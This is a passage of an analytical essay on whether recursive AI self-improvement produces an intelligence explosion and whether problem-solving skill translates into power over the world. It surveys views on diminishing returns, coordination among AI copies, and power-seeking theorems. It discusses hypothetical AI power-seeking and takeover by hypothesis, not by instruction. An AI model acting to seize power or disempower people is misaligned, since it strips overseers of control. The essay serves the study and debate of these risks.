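Against this, Yudkowsky points to human evolution. The step from *Homo erectus* to *Homo sapiens* didn't take ten times as long as the step from *Australopithecus* to *Homo erectus*, as it might have if each gain in intelligence had been exponentially harder than the last. He calls this version of the argument heavily oversimplified. The comparison is also hard to use as a measurement, because nobody knows whether the two steps were equally large.

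The futurist Ramez Naam raises a different objection, that making a mind more intelligent is probably much harder than it looks. He calculates that if the difficulty grows with the square of the intelligence, an AI twice as intelligent as the team that built it could design a successor only about 1.4 (√2) times as intelligent as the team, or about 70% as intelligent as the AI itself. Gwern, in *Complexity no Bar to AI*, replies that this can't be literally right, since the AI could make an equally intelligent successor by copying itself. Naam's calculation also holds the amount of computation fixed, but an AI could try to get more.

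Gwern also argues against a broader version of the objection. According to this version, most tasks an intelligent agent faces belong to classes of problem that quickly become intractable as they grow. The best agent can therefore solve only slightly larger problems than its rivals and gains only slightly more from them, so it has little effect on the world in the long run.

His first reply is that the theorems about intractable problems usually concern exact answers in the worst case, and people rarely need those. For the travelling salesman problem, a standard example of a hard problem, researchers have found a tour of 1,904,711 cities that is at most 0.0474% longer than the shortest possible. An agent can also change the problem. For example, a warehouse robot that sees poorly can follow lines painted on the floor.

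Gwern's other replies concern what happens at a given level of difficulty. Two programs can face the same exponential growth while one runs a million times faster. A small lead can also bring a large reward, as in a race, and many small leads add up. Gwern compares the chess champion Magnus Carlsen's highest rating with that of a leading 2016 program. These ratings give the program an expected score of 94% per game. If we treat that score as its chance of winning each game, its chance of winning a five-game match is 99.8%.

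These replies show that hard problems need not keep AI weak. They don't establish premise 3, since an AI could be far better than people at almost everything and still take longer to make each further improvement than the last. Approximation also doesn't help when only an exact answer works, as with the code to a safe.

### What a logarithmic return implies

In blind search, each doubling of the number of tries adds only about one bit. This severely limits an AI that keeps using the same blind method. But self-improvement changes the method, and we can't predict the effect of that from this logarithmic relationship alone.

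Suppose each improvement to a search program takes twice as many tries to find as the one before. That is a logarithmic return, because doubling the total number of tries adds one improvement. Suppose also that each improvement makes the program faster by a constant factor, and that the first takes a day to find:

| Each improvement multiplies speed by | Time for the tenth improvement | Time for the first ten |
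|---|---|---|
| 1 (no change) | 512 days | 1,023 days |
| 1.5 | 13 days | 50 days |
| 2 | 1 day | 10 days |
| 2.5 | 3.2 hours | 4.5 days |

The return on tries is equally low in every row. Progress slows, stays steady or accelerates depending on how the gain in speed compares with the growth in difficulty.

In the last row, each improvement takes 80% as long as the one before, so the program would find infinitely many within five days, which is impossible in practice. Ord shows in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, a paper from the research organisation Forethought, that growth can't reach infinity at a fixed date unless the time for one round of improvement rapidly approaches zero. If every round includes a six-hour test, the program can't make more than four improvements a day, though four would still make it 39 times faster each day. Forethought's *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion*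 distinguishes loops that improve only software from loops with longer delays that also improve chip design or chip production.

Logarithmic returns also don't determine how much each gain is worth. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, has written that a model's intelligence is roughly the logarithm of the resources behind it, but that the value of steady gains in intelligence grows faster than exponentially. If each doubling of resources adds one step of intelligence, and each step only doubles the value, then value grows in proportion to resources. Notes from the Circus' *Intelligence Is Not a Quantity* objects that nobody has shown that intelligence comes in equal steps along a single line. Without agreed steps, whether returns look logarithmic depends as much on the chosen scale as on the AI.

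Finally, growth can stay fast despite poor returns if the inputs grow fast enough. The Korea Times article cites research by the economist Nicholas Bloom and three co-authors, who found that doubling the density of computer chips now takes more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s. Chip density kept doubling for decades because the industry could afford to hire the additional researchers. An AI might supply researchers far more cheaply, but chips, electricity and money could still run short.

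Estimates of the actual return differ. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) concludes from past progress that the feedback loop could overcome diminishing returns once AI automates AI research. Naam, in *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?*, estimates that the loop would have to be five to ten times as strong to sustain itself, though he adds that forecasters have repeatedly underestimated AI. According to Noahpinion, METR guesses that AI is responsible for perhaps 80% of a recent acceleration in progress at Anthropic. These findings can all be correct, because AI can speed up research a great deal without each gain being enough to produce the next.

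Running more copies of an AI may not make it much more capable. Naam finds in *Can a Million AI Agents Create Superintelligence?* that running many agents in parallel mostly produces answers sooner and adds much less to the difficulty of the problems they can solve. Interconnects' *Lossy self-improvement* likewise predicts that more agents will bring more repetition and waste. But researchers can only measure today's agents, and a better way of dividing research among them would change the result.

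### From solving problems to power over the world

Even if these arguments succeed and an AI becomes extremely good at hitting narrow targets, whether it has great power over the world depends on which targets it can hit. If they include laws, elections and the use of armies, the AI is powerful by definition, and concluding that it has power adds nothing. If they are mathematical proofs, the conclusion needs further support, because skill at hitting narrow targets can exist without power. For example, a program that subtracts 1,000-bit numbers scores 1,000 bits but has no control over the world. Power can also be exercised through a simple act, as when a president signs an order that may decide the fate of millions.

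Patel (2026), in *The mistake of conflating intelligence and power*, argues that if intelligence means the ability to achieve goals in many domains, Stalin would be the most intelligent person who ever lived. In his view, power comes mostly from having the authority and trust to make many people work together. Richard Trevithick, who invented the high-pressure steam engine, died poor, although having many people like him helped Britain build an empire. Patel accepts that an AI could have a politician's skills and drives, but argues that training on tasks such as coding does little to produce them. He expects automated firms to outcompete everyone else in ordinary markets, rather than a single AI to outthink humanity.

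A commenter replied that thousands of nearly identical copies of an AI could cooperate on shared goals without the politics that people need, and that one system could combine a physicist's knowledge with a politician's understanding of people. This answers part of Patel's objection. Copies may trust one another easily, but they still need land, equipment and legal permission from people who may not trust them. However, people can also simply give an AI authority. A bank that lets an AI approve loans, for example, gives it power over borrowers regardless of how well it searches.

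The Korea Times article makes a similar case about physical resources. According to the historian Alex Wellerstein, Los Alamos, where the physicists designed the atomic bomb, accounted for 4% of the Manhattan Project's cost of almost $2 billion, while the plants that produced uranium and plutonium accounted for 80%. If the physicists had worked for nothing, the project would have cost almost as much. But cost is a poor measure of what better thinking could have contributed, because a cheaper way to produce the uranium would have reduced the largest expense.

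An AI that could gain power might not try to take all of it. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) examines theorems by Turner and colleagues that are supposed to show that agents tend to keep their options open. The paper accepts that very capable agents may value options, as people do, but says this doesn't mean they would cause a catastrophe to preserve them. It also cites Dmitri Gallow's argument that disempowering humans could close off options by leaving fewer agents to interact with. These arguments show that we can't conclude that an AI would try to take all power just because it values options, but they aren't evidence that a particular AI would be safe.

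Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, accept that AI will be transformative and expect its capabilities to keep improving quickly. They also take seriously the possibility that AI will automate AI research. But they argue that the speed of human and organisational change will limit how fast society is transformed more than progress in capabilities will. In medicine, for example, AI may speed up drug discovery while clinical trials still take years. They therefore ask how trials could become faster, such as by doing more of the testing on computers.

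Noahpinion doesn't discuss their essay but gives the best reason to doubt that slow organisations will hold AI back for long. The post argues, citing studies of electrification and computer-controlled machines, that once a technology becomes useful enough to pay for itself, its local effect on productivity is very rapid and soon complete. But this evidence comes from places that had already decided to adopt a technology. A whole country takes decades to electrify, even though a factory can change quickly once electric power pays. In July 2026, soon after AI had disproved the Jacobian conjecture, Noahpinion's *What will more intelligence actually do for us?* observed that daily life had hardly changed.

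Patel's automated firms suggest a further reply. If new companies run by AI can replace old ones, they don't have to wait for the old ones to reorganise. That could remove many of the delays that Kapoor and colleagues have in mind, especially in software and finance. It would speed up a new medicine less, because an automated drug company would still have to persuade patients to join its trials and wait five years to see a side effect that takes that long to appear.
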